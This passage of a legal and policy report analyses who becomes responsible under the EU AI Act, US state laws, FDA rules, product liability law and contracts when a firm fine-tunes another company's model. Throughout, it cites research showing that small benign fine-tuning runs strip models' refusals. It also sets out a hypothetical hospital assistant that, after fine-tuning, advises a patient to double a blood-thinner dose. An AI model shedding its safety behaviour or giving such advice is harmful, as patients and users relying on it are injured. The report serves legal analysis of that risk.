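The second figure can be much stricter than the ordinary test. If the 70-billion-parameter model has no systemic-risk classification and its developer has kept the training details secret, the threshold falls by a factor of 63, from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²². The firm in the example would still be about 530 times below it. To become a provider, it would have to train on about 79 billion tokens, far more text than most companies own.

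### Why the test does not track safety drift

Controlled experiments have found that fine-tuning far below this threshold can make a model much less safe. In an experiment by He and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from Alpaca weakened its refusals. Meta had trained the underlying model on 2 trillion tokens, so the threshold is about 667 billion tokens. If the examples averaged 200 tokens each, one pass through them used 20,000 tokens, or about one 33-millionth of the threshold.

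The amount of computing power is also a poor predictor of which models will lose their safety behaviour. In the SafeTune experiments, the same code dataset removed most of one small model's refusals and barely affected another's, yet the test would classify both cases the same way.

The broader criterion behind the one-third test doesn't solve this problem. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without changing its generality or capabilities. Systemic risk concerns safety, but the Act limits the term to risks that come from the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. A medical assistant that has lost its caution about emergencies could hurt its users without posing a systemic risk under that definition.

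The Commission set a high threshold for computing power because it did not want every modification to create a new provider. It cites EU product rules under which only important changes make a product new. It expects a model modified with enough computing power to meet the threshold to differ significantly from the original and to contain a lot of new data, which would justify new documentation and a new copyright policy. It also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change systemic risk.

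A relative threshold is meant to treat large and small models equally, since training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold. It describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

The argument about foresight would also support a lower threshold, because developers cannot reliably predict how a small fine-tuning run will affect refusals. But a lower threshold alone would do little for safety. Unless the original model has systemic risk, the new provider's duties mostly concern documentation and copyright, and meeting them would not reveal that a chatbot now answers questions about making drugs.

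### Special cases for model providers

A firm that crosses the threshold has narrower duties than the original developer. Its documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data the firm added. If the original model has systemic risk, though, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The firm must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

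A firm may have these duties even if it keeps the model private. Under the guidelines, a firm counts as placing a general-purpose model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank's private model for deciding loan applications could meet either condition.

In hosted fine-tuning, it is less clear whether the customer or the host has modified the model. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor, but leaves the question to be decided case by case. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third test never applies to the original provider's own fine-tuning, so if the host is also the original developer and counts as the modifier, the result is probably still the developer's model.

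A firm can also become a model's provider without training it. Some developers do not allow their model to be distributed or used in the EU. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU and a firm still builds the model into a system for the EU market, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider. A firm should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion before it starts work.

### Duties for the system

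The rules for a system depend on its purpose, and the heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses. Annex III of the Act lists these uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

The firms that most often fine-tune models build some systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk and some that it doesn't. Tools that assess a person's creditworthiness are high-risk, as are systems that help judges research the law. Tools that detect financial fraud are not high-risk, and a law firm's internal research assistant generally isn't either. Most customer-service chatbots also aren't high-risk, but their providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. According to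 *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document it, allow for human oversight and make it accurate and robust. The provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. Providers do this themselves for most uses in Annex III, but many medical devices need an assessment by an outside body.

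These requirements apply to the finished system, so they cover any changes caused by fine-tuning. A lender that put a tool like Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant into service in the EU would have to find and address its biased answers, even if the training run was tens of thousands of times too small to make the lender the model's provider.

By contrast, if a shop is below the one-third threshold and its chatbot isn't high-risk, the Act does not require the shop to repeat the developer's safety tests, even if the chatbot no longer refuses most of the requests it used to refuse. Other laws still apply, including data protection law and the rules on compensation for injury.

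A provider can also decide that a system in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. The provider must register the system and document its assessment, which an authority can overrule.

### How Article 25 turns a firm into a provider

A firm that builds its own system around a fine-tuned model is normally the system's provider from the start. Article 25 covers firms that begin with somebody else's system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the current text, gives three ways in which such a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

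- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Fine-tuning is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of these. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and uses it to filter job applicants. The company writes a prompt template, sends in the CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. It has changed no weights but has become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, published the paper in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

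The table applies the rules to four typical projects. In each, the training is far below the one-third threshold.

| What the firm does | Provider of the model? | Provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a model to answer questions about deliveries | No | No |
| Fine-tunes a model and builds its own credit-scoring tool | No | Yes, as the system's maker |
| Retrains a recruitment system it bought, outside the seller's plan | No | Yes, if the change is substantial |
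| Prompts a general chatbot to rank job applicants | No | Yes, through the new purpose |

Suppose a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and people in the personnel department start using it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this changes the assistant's purpose enough to make the company a provider. A low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. The problem is worse with agents, which may carry out a high-risk task that nobody specifically assigned them.

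### When fine-tuning is a substantial modification

Under the Act, a substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment.

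This definition matches safety drift much more closely than the one-third test does, because it depends on the effect of a change rather than the computing power used to make it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples could meet the definition if it made a recruitment tool less accurate for older applicants. Schnurr lists fine-tuning on different data as a change that may alter a system's risks, along with new filters, revised system prompts and changes to human oversight.

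The difficulty is that a firm that skips testing may have become a provider without knowing it.

If the original provider described future retraining in its conformity assessment and set limits for the results, retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. Schnurr observes that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how much the initial assessment covers. A broad assessment takes more work but gives customers more room to adapt the system, while a narrow one leaves reassessment to whoever makes the next change.

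Schnurr illustrates the uncertainty with a retailer's recruitment system. The system's seller had it assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then adds attendance records and performance reviews, uses the system to decide on promotions, and has it analyse video recordings of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. But it is uncertain whether the retailer would become a provider if it only lowered the score needed for the shortlist, or only retrained the system each year on the latest applications, even though retraining could shift the results for different demographic groups.

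Retraining one system can also cause safety problems in others that use its output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use that score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm levels on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it on data from more recent patients, within its approved plan. The scores become more accurate for elderly patients, but they now differ from the scores the other systems were tested with. Those systems may perform worse, although nobody has substantially modified any of them.

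Under EU product guidance, a firm need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification did not affect, which reduces testing costs somewhat. This is easier to apply to a machine with a new motor than to a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning can change behaviour well outside the firm's subject, so the firm would need evidence before it could call any behaviour unaffected.

The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that they list changes that do and do not qualify, as guidance on software in medical devices already does.

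### What the original provider must hand over

Once a firm becomes a system's provider under Article 25, the original provider no longer has that role for the modified system but must still cooperate. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 specify that this cooperation includes providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing.

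The original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A firm that ignores the restriction still becomes the provider, with all the duties, but loses its right to the help. It may then have to show that the system is safe without knowing how the original provider tested it.

However, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not keep the original provider out of the high-risk rules. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, if a provider's marketing or examples promote high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose would include them despite the exclusion. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the draft as not strictly binding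 but likely to influence regulators.

The duty to cooperate applies to providers of systems, so it doesn't help a firm that downloaded only a model. For that firm, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of the high-risk system and the supplier of the model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open-source.

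It is unclear how this will work for a model that thousands of firms download without contacting its developer. A standard licence might serve as the agreement, but few licences promise technical help. Developers of genuinely open-source models are also exempt from the separate duty to give documentation to firms that build on their models, unless the model has systemic risk. A hospital that chose an open model to keep patient data in-house could therefore have the least information about how the developer trained it.

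The 2026 amendments made breaches of these cooperation and agreement duties punishable by fines. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms.

### When the EU rules apply

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

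The high-risk rules, including Article 25, do not apply yet. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and the setting up of national authorities were delayed. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and says the rest are still in development.

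High-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore put a credit-scoring tool into service in November 2027 and keep using it without meeting the high-risk requirements. Fine-tuning it again in 2028 might end the exemption, but the amending law does not define a significant change of design or mention retraining. The exemption gives firms a reason not to retrain an old model, even when retraining would make it safer.

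### State laws in the United States

Several American laws also mention firms that modify models, but their approaches differ. In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed a law on AI systems that make or strongly influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. In August 2025 it postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 to allow more time for revision, so a firm needs to check the current text before relying on the original definitions.

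In the 2024 version, a company counted as a developer if it "intentionally and substantially" modified an AI system, meaning it made a deliberate change that created a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of unlawful discrimination. Changes from continued learning did not count if the company had planned for them in its first impact assessment. Like the EU's definition of substantial modification, this one depended on risk and prior planning, with no threshold for computing power. A lender could have met it by fine-tuning on a very small dataset if the model then began to treat applicants differently by religion, but not if the model only stopped refusing questions about weapons.

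California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does set a threshold based on computing power. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example used about a sixteenth of the threshold, and fine-tuning it on 150 million tokens would increase its total by only 0.001%.

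The wording is less clear for a firm that fine-tunes another company's model when that model is already above the 10²⁶ threshold. If the original developer's training counts towards the firm's total, even a short fine-tuning run could make the firm a frontier developer. If only the firm's own computing power counts, almost no customising firm will qualify. The second reading better fits the law's focus on the largest AI companies, but the text also allows the first. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Many banks and insurers earn more than that, so the revenue limit would not exempt them.

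New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The version the legislature passed that June also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million. It separately covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the cost exceeded $5 million. Few firms spend that much to adapt a model. The amended law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Because its definitions are closer to California's, it could create the same uncertainty about whose computing power counts.

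### Changes to AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software according to its intended medical use. A model that drafts discharge letters for a doctor to check is less likely to count as a medical device than one that recommends a treatment. If the FDA has cleared the software for sale as a device, its maker generally needs a new clearance for a major change in intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Fine-tuning can cause either kind of change, even with a small amount of data.

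In 2022, Congress allowed device makers to have future changes approved in advance, because waiting for a new clearance after every retraining would be slow. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks that the plan include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker can then retrain the model without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the results stay within the plan's limits.

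The testing protocol matters most when a model loses safety behaviour unpredictably. A plan that sets a pass mark only for diagnostic accuracy could allow the release of a version that has become overconfident or stopped advising emergency patients to go to hospital. The maker can prevent this by including those behaviours in the protocol and comparing each new version with the one the FDA cleared.

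The maker's approved plan does not cover a customer that fine-tunes the device on its own initiative. Under FDA rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a remanufacturer and has a manufacturer's responsibilities. A company that bought a cleared diagnostic tool, fine-tuned it on its own scans and sold the result could need its own clearance, even if the maker had permission for similar training.

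## Who pays for harm under product liability and negligence law

A regulator can fine a firm before anyone suffers harm, and the money goes to the state. A victim who wants compensation has to bring a claim and show that someone else is legally responsible for the harm. A firm may owe damages even if it has met every duty under the AI Act. If it breaches a duty but nobody is hurt, it may owe no damages.

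Suppose a hospital group downloads an open-weight model from a technology company, fine-tunes it on its own discharge letters, and deploys it to answer patients' questions after they go home. A woman taking a blood thinner asks what to do about a missed dose. The original model would have declined to suggest a dose and referred her to her pharmacist. But the letters are full of confident dosing instructions, and the fine-tuned model recommends a double dose. She takes it and suffers serious bleeding.

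A pending California case has some similar facts, though it does not concern a fine-tuned model. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine.

### What the patient has to prove

In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her injury by that failure. Under strict liability, she has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, regardless of how careful the defendant was. If the hospital group tested its assistant thoroughly and still missed the fault, it would probably win a negligence case but could lose one under strict liability.

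In EU law, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public can reasonably expect or the law requires. American courts often ask whether the maker could have used a safer design or should have warned about a danger.

To prove causation, the patient must show that she took the double dose because of the assistant's answer and that it caused the bleeding. A court that has to divide the cost between the hospital group and the developer may also ask whether fine-tuning produced the answer. Because models usually answer partly at random, an expert would put her question to both versions many times. If the original gives dangerous advice in a share p₀ of its answers and the fine-tuned model does so in a larger share p₁, the probability that fine-tuning was responsible for one dangerous answer is roughly

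(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the shares are 5% and 60%, the result is 92%. If they are 10% and 15%, it is only 33%, so the original model would probably have given dangerous advice too. The result passes 50%, the usual standard of proof in American civil cases, when fine-tuning more than doubles the share of dangerous answers. The formula assumes that fine-tuning never prevents a dangerous answer.

### Software as a product in EU law

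The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, No. 2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law that did not mention software. It keeps strict liability and defines software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims, give AI systems as an example of software. The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

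If the hospital group launches its assistant in 2027, the new rules apply to it. It is less clear which rules apply to the developer if it released the original model before the new rules took effect, because the old law still governs products released before then.

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, although an insurer that has paid for a patient's treatment may be able to take over the claim. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. People harmed by the kinds of biased loan assessments and leaks of customer details that researchers have found in fine-tuned models would therefore usually have to claim under other laws.

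The Directive excludes information, so a wrong dose in an e-book would not make the book a defective product. A defendant could argue that an assistant's answer is information too. The patient would reply that she is complaining about the software that produced the answer, and the Directive expressly includes AI systems, which supports her argument.

The Directive does not define "software", so it is also uncertain whether the term covers a file of model weights. This may matter little once the hospital group has built the weights into its assistant, because a component can be any item, physical or not, that forms part of a product.

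### The hospital group as manufacturer

The hospital group is easier to sue than the original model's developer. Under the Directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name or makes it for their own use. The group developed the assistant, so it is the manufacturer even though another company trained the original model. Public funding would not exempt it, since under the recitals, products made for a publicly funded service count as commercial. The group is also liable for defective components that it built in, so the patient does not have to find out whether the fault came from the original model or the fine-tuning.

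Under a separate rule in the Directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. This rule could have applied if the group had bought a finished patient assistant and fine-tuned that.

If product safety law sets a threshold for substantial changes to the product concerned, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

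A medical assistant that gives doses after fine-tuning that it used to withhold is clearly riskier. But the seller of a customisable assistant may well have foreseen fine-tuning in its risk assessment, even if it did not foresee this result. The more fully the seller considers such changes in advance, the harder it may be to show that the customer made a substantial modification.

A firm that becomes a manufacturer by modifying a product is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This defence is straightforward for a workshop that replaces a machine's motor and faces a claim about its brakes. A fine-tuned model has no such obvious parts, because even LoRA spreads its changes throughout the matrices it adjusts. The hospital group's best evidence would be a test in which the original model gave the same dangerous advice. Here the original would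 have declined, so the defence would probably fail.

A disclaimer would not help the group much either because, according to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A contract cannot limit the group's liability to the patient, but a court may reduce her compensation if she was also at fault, for example by ignoring a nurse's clear instruction never to double a dose.

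In most cases, the right to compensation expires ten years after the product goes on the market or into service. If retraining is a substantial modification, a new ten-year period begins when the modified version is supplied or first used. Within that period, the patient must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

### The developer as maker of a component

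The Directive also makes a component's manufacturer liable if a defect in the component made the finished product defective. To succeed against the developer, the patient would have to show that the original model was defective. The developer could answer that the model it released would have told her to ring her pharmacist.

She could argue that the model was defective because it lost its safety behaviour so easily. Qi and colleagues' evidence that safety training can be shallow would support her. If a developer promotes a model for businesses to fine-tune, its customers might reasonably expect that behaviour to survive training on ordinary letters. But the legal test concerns the safety the public can expect, and most people have no expectations about model weights. Releasing a sturdier model later would not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

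Even if the patient proves a defect, the developer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. The developer cannot use this defence if the defect was caused by a substantial modification or by software, such as an update, that was within the developer's control. The developer has control over changes that it "authorises or consents to", and also has control if it can supply updates.

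Open-weight licences commonly permit modification, so on a literal reading of the Directive, the developer has consented to the hospital group's fine-tuning. Under one of its recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making it technically possible to add a component, or by not prohibiting it. This supports a narrower reading, but the recital concerns adding components, and a licence that expressly allows changes goes further than not prohibiting them. The Directive does not settle the question, and a court might still hesitate to hold a developer responsible for changes made by thousands of firms it has never dealt with.

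The argument for control is stronger in hosted fine-tuning, because the host runs the training and can update or withdraw the model.

As the maker of a component, the developer can also avoid liability by proving that the design of the finished product caused the defect. This defence has no exception for changes within the developer's control. The developer would point to the group's choice of training data and its decision to let the model answer dosing questions without a pharmacist's approval. This is probably the developer's best defence, unless the patient can show that almost any ordinary fine-tuning would have removed the model's caution.

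Either defendant could try to prove that the defect was impossible to discover with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. What the defendant itself knew is irrelevant. Some countries may exclude this defence, and it would be difficult to use here because asking both models a set of dosing questions could have revealed the change.

If the hospital group and the developer are both liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. If the hospital group pays her €400,000, it can then seek a contribution from the developer, but the amount depends on national law. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue an importer or authorised representative. But there may be neither when a hospital downloads weights directly from an American or Chinese company.

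### The open-source exclusion

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing software in a public repository does not by itself count as commercial activity. If a university released the model as free and open-source software outside a commercial activity, the patient could not sue it under the Directive. She could still sue the hospital group over the same defect, because the group built the model into its own product.

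An open-weight model does not automatically qualify as free and open-source software. The recitals describe such software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Some open-weight licences restrict commercial use, and some developers release the weights without the code or data they used in training. It is uncertain whether a permissive licence for the weights alone is enough.

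The meaning of commercial activity matters just as much. A company acts commercially if it charges for software or supplies it in exchange for personal data that it uses for most purposes. The Directive also covers products that a company supplies free as part of its business. If a developer gives away weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service, the patient has a good argument that the release was commercial. A court would decide this from the facts, and calling the model "open" in marketing would not settle it.

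### Evidence and presumptions

The patient normally has no access to the model, its training data or the tests. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including new documents compiled from information the defendant already has. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document.

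The court presumes that the product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, or if the patient shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. A breach of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could therefore help her claim once those requirements apply.

Technical complexity can also lower the burden of proof. If it makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the patient only has to show that the defect or link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The recitals mention machine learning and cases where a claimant would have to explain how an AI system works internally. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

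A record of the original and fine-tuned models' answers to the same questions would help both sides. If it shows that the hospital group saw the new dosing advice and launched anyway, it would strengthen a negligence claim too. Careful testing that found no sign of the problem would help the group against that claim, though it would not defeat strict liability. A group that kept neither the original weights nor its test results could find it hard to rebut a presumption.

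### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

An EU directive generally affects disputes between private parties through national legislation. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for adopting that legislation. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had held a public consultation but had not yet sent a bill to parliament. If a country misses the deadline, its judges should interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but the patient may have to rely partly on the old rules.

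The Directive leaves negligence claims to national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, through rules on disclosure and a presumed link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. It later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI product. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over reviving AI liability rules.

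The withdrawal matters more to a loan applicant treated unfairly by a fine-tuned model than to the injured patient, who can use product liability law. The applicant may have to prove the case under discrimination or negligence rules that differ between countries.

### Component makers and altered products in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, so the outcome could depend on where the patient lives. American courts have generally treated hospitals as providers of services rather than sellers of products. The patient would therefore probably sue the hospital group for negligence or malpractice and the developer under product liability law.

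Under the component-parts doctrine, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker of a sound component can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The maker is not liable merely because someone else used a sound component badly.

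A developer that only publishes weights has a good defence under this doctrine. It did not choose the discharge letters or help build the assistant, and the original model would have refused. A developer whose engineers helped the hospital group choose the data and settings would have a weaker defence. Routine technical support probably does not count as substantial participation, since courts have required more than ordinary cooperation between a supplier and its customer.

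The substantial-alteration defence applies when someone changes a product after it leaves the maker. The traditional strict liability rule covers a product that reaches the user without substantial change. States disagree about changes the maker could have foreseen, and in many states such a change does not automatically protect the maker.

New York has been more favourable to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The state's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for the altered design, despite evidence that it could have foreseen the change. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court held that a maker may still have a duty to warn about the danger of such a change.

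A developer would compare the model's lost refusals to the missing guard. The comparison is imperfect because the factory cut the hole deliberately and anyone could see it, whereas the hospital group did not mean to weaken the model's caution and might not notice that it had. A failure-to-warn claim may therefore be more likely to succeed than a claim that the original design was defective.

Under Florida negligence law, a defendant has a duty of care if its conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk to others and it can control that risk. The hospital group controls the assistant throughout its use. An open-weight developer controls the safety training and the decision to release, but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

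### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most relevant American ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, along with its two founders (both previously at Google) and Google itself.

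Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. On 21 May 2025 the court let the claim against Google as a component maker continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

The court held that Garcia had adequately alleged both that Google supplied a component and that it substantially participated in integrating it. She alleged that Google built the original version of the underlying model, contributed intellectual property, and provided computing services that Character Technologies could not have done without. Her component claim would have failed if she had alleged only that the company used technology similar to what Google had made public.

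In the hospital case, the ruling helps a developer whose published research only inspired someone else's model. It gives less protection to a developer that published the model's weights, because the hospital group has built those into its assistant. A company that provides hosted fine-tuning is closer to Google's alleged role because it supplies both the model and the computing. However, hosting is often a standard service, and when the court allowed a separate claim for aiding and abetting, it stressed that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

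That separate claim required actual knowledge of wrongdoing. To show it, Garcia relied partly on research by Google employees into the dangers of its models, which the court considered sufficient for the claim to continue. A developer's internal safety tests after fine-tuning could become evidence in the same way. Avoiding such tests would be a poor defence to negligence, because negligence also covers risks the developer should have known about.

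The defendants also argued that the app was a service, not a product. The court treated it as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. The hospital's patient would therefore have a stronger claim based on the loss of the model's refusal behaviour than on the sentence recommending a double dose. Defendants will argue that the two claims are the same in substance.

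Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Google's denial that it designed the app or any component of it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties settled before a decision on the merits, so no court tested that denial at trial. It also treats whether the chatbot was a product as an open question. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for lawyers, gives the ruling more weight, as part of a trend towards judging software by its function and design. Both readings are reasonable for an early ruling by a trial court, which other courts do not have to follow.

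### AI cases in 2026

Claims against AI companies have multiplied since then. An order of 3 February in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together lawsuits against OpenAI from several counties. The National Law Review counts twelve, in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI released it without enough safety testing. By July there were about two dozen such lawsuits, and the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

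OpenAI and Google still dispute that product liability applies to their chatbots. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over a mass shooting, partly on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product. Google made a related argument in May in a case about its Gemini chatbot, saying that the complaint describes design faults but really concerns the chatbot's output, as summarised in MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026).

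Other rulings have allowed cases to continue without deciding who is liable for a defective model. In April a federal judge ruled that a parallel lawsuit in state court was not enough reason to dismiss a murder-suicide case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports a July ruling on false statements by Google's AI, but that case concerned defamation rather than product safety.

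In nearly all these cases, the main defendant both developed the model and ran the chatbot, so the court does not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a firm that customised the model. None concerns harm caused when one firm fine-tuned another's model, and it is unclear whether any court has decided such a case.

### How evidence of safety drift affects each defendant

A court in a negligence case would ask what a reasonable hospital group should have known before launch. Researchers have reported since October 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The clinical assistant that Seth and colleagues trained became less safe while its exam score barely fell. A hospital group that checked only the quality of its discharge letters would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the loss of caution.

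The group could reply that most of this research tests requests about weapons, drugs and fraud, not patients' questions about missed doses, and that the results vary widely, with some published medical models doing better than their originals. But a hospital should know, even without research on that exact question, that wrong doses are dangerous, and unpredictable results are a reason to test each model. The argument works better for a group that tested dosing questions, repeated each one enough times, had a pharmacist review the answers, and found nothing wrong.

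The same research shows that the developer could foresee customers weakening a model's safety through ordinary use. The patient can also cite published methods for preserving refusals to argue that a design that better withstood fine-tuning was possible. The developer can answer that these methods have had mixed results and that it cannot choose a customer's data or settings. Springer and colleagues' argument that some weakening is inevitable would help the developer defend its design, but would also give it a reason to warn customers.

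Responsibility could shift between the defendants depending on how widely the risk is known. In many American states, a maker has less need to warn a professional buyer about a danger the buyer already understands. If hospitals generally know that fine-tuning can weaker safety, a failure-to-warn claim against the developer becomes harder to win and a negligence claim against the hospital group becomes easier. A developer that encourages hospitals to fine-tune its model without telling them to retest it has a weaker defense if the risk is known mostly to machine-learning researchers. A specific warning in the model's documentation would help the developer in either case, and a hospital group that ignored it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

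## What contracts, licences and insurance policies assign to each party

A developer and a customising firm can agree in advance who will pay for a claim, such as one from an injured patient. Usually the developer or host writes the agreement and the firm accepts it unchanged. Standard terms leave the firm with most of the risk of a fine-tuned model, including the risk that fine-tuning has weakened the model's safety behaviour.

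### Terms for hosted fine-tuning

OpenAI is withdrawing self-service fine-tuning in stages. Since 2 July 2026 it has refused new training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Tessl, a software vendor, wrote after OpenAI's May announcement that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of some OpenAI models, is also adding customisation of NVIDIA's open models to its Foundry service, according to Salvator's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (2026).

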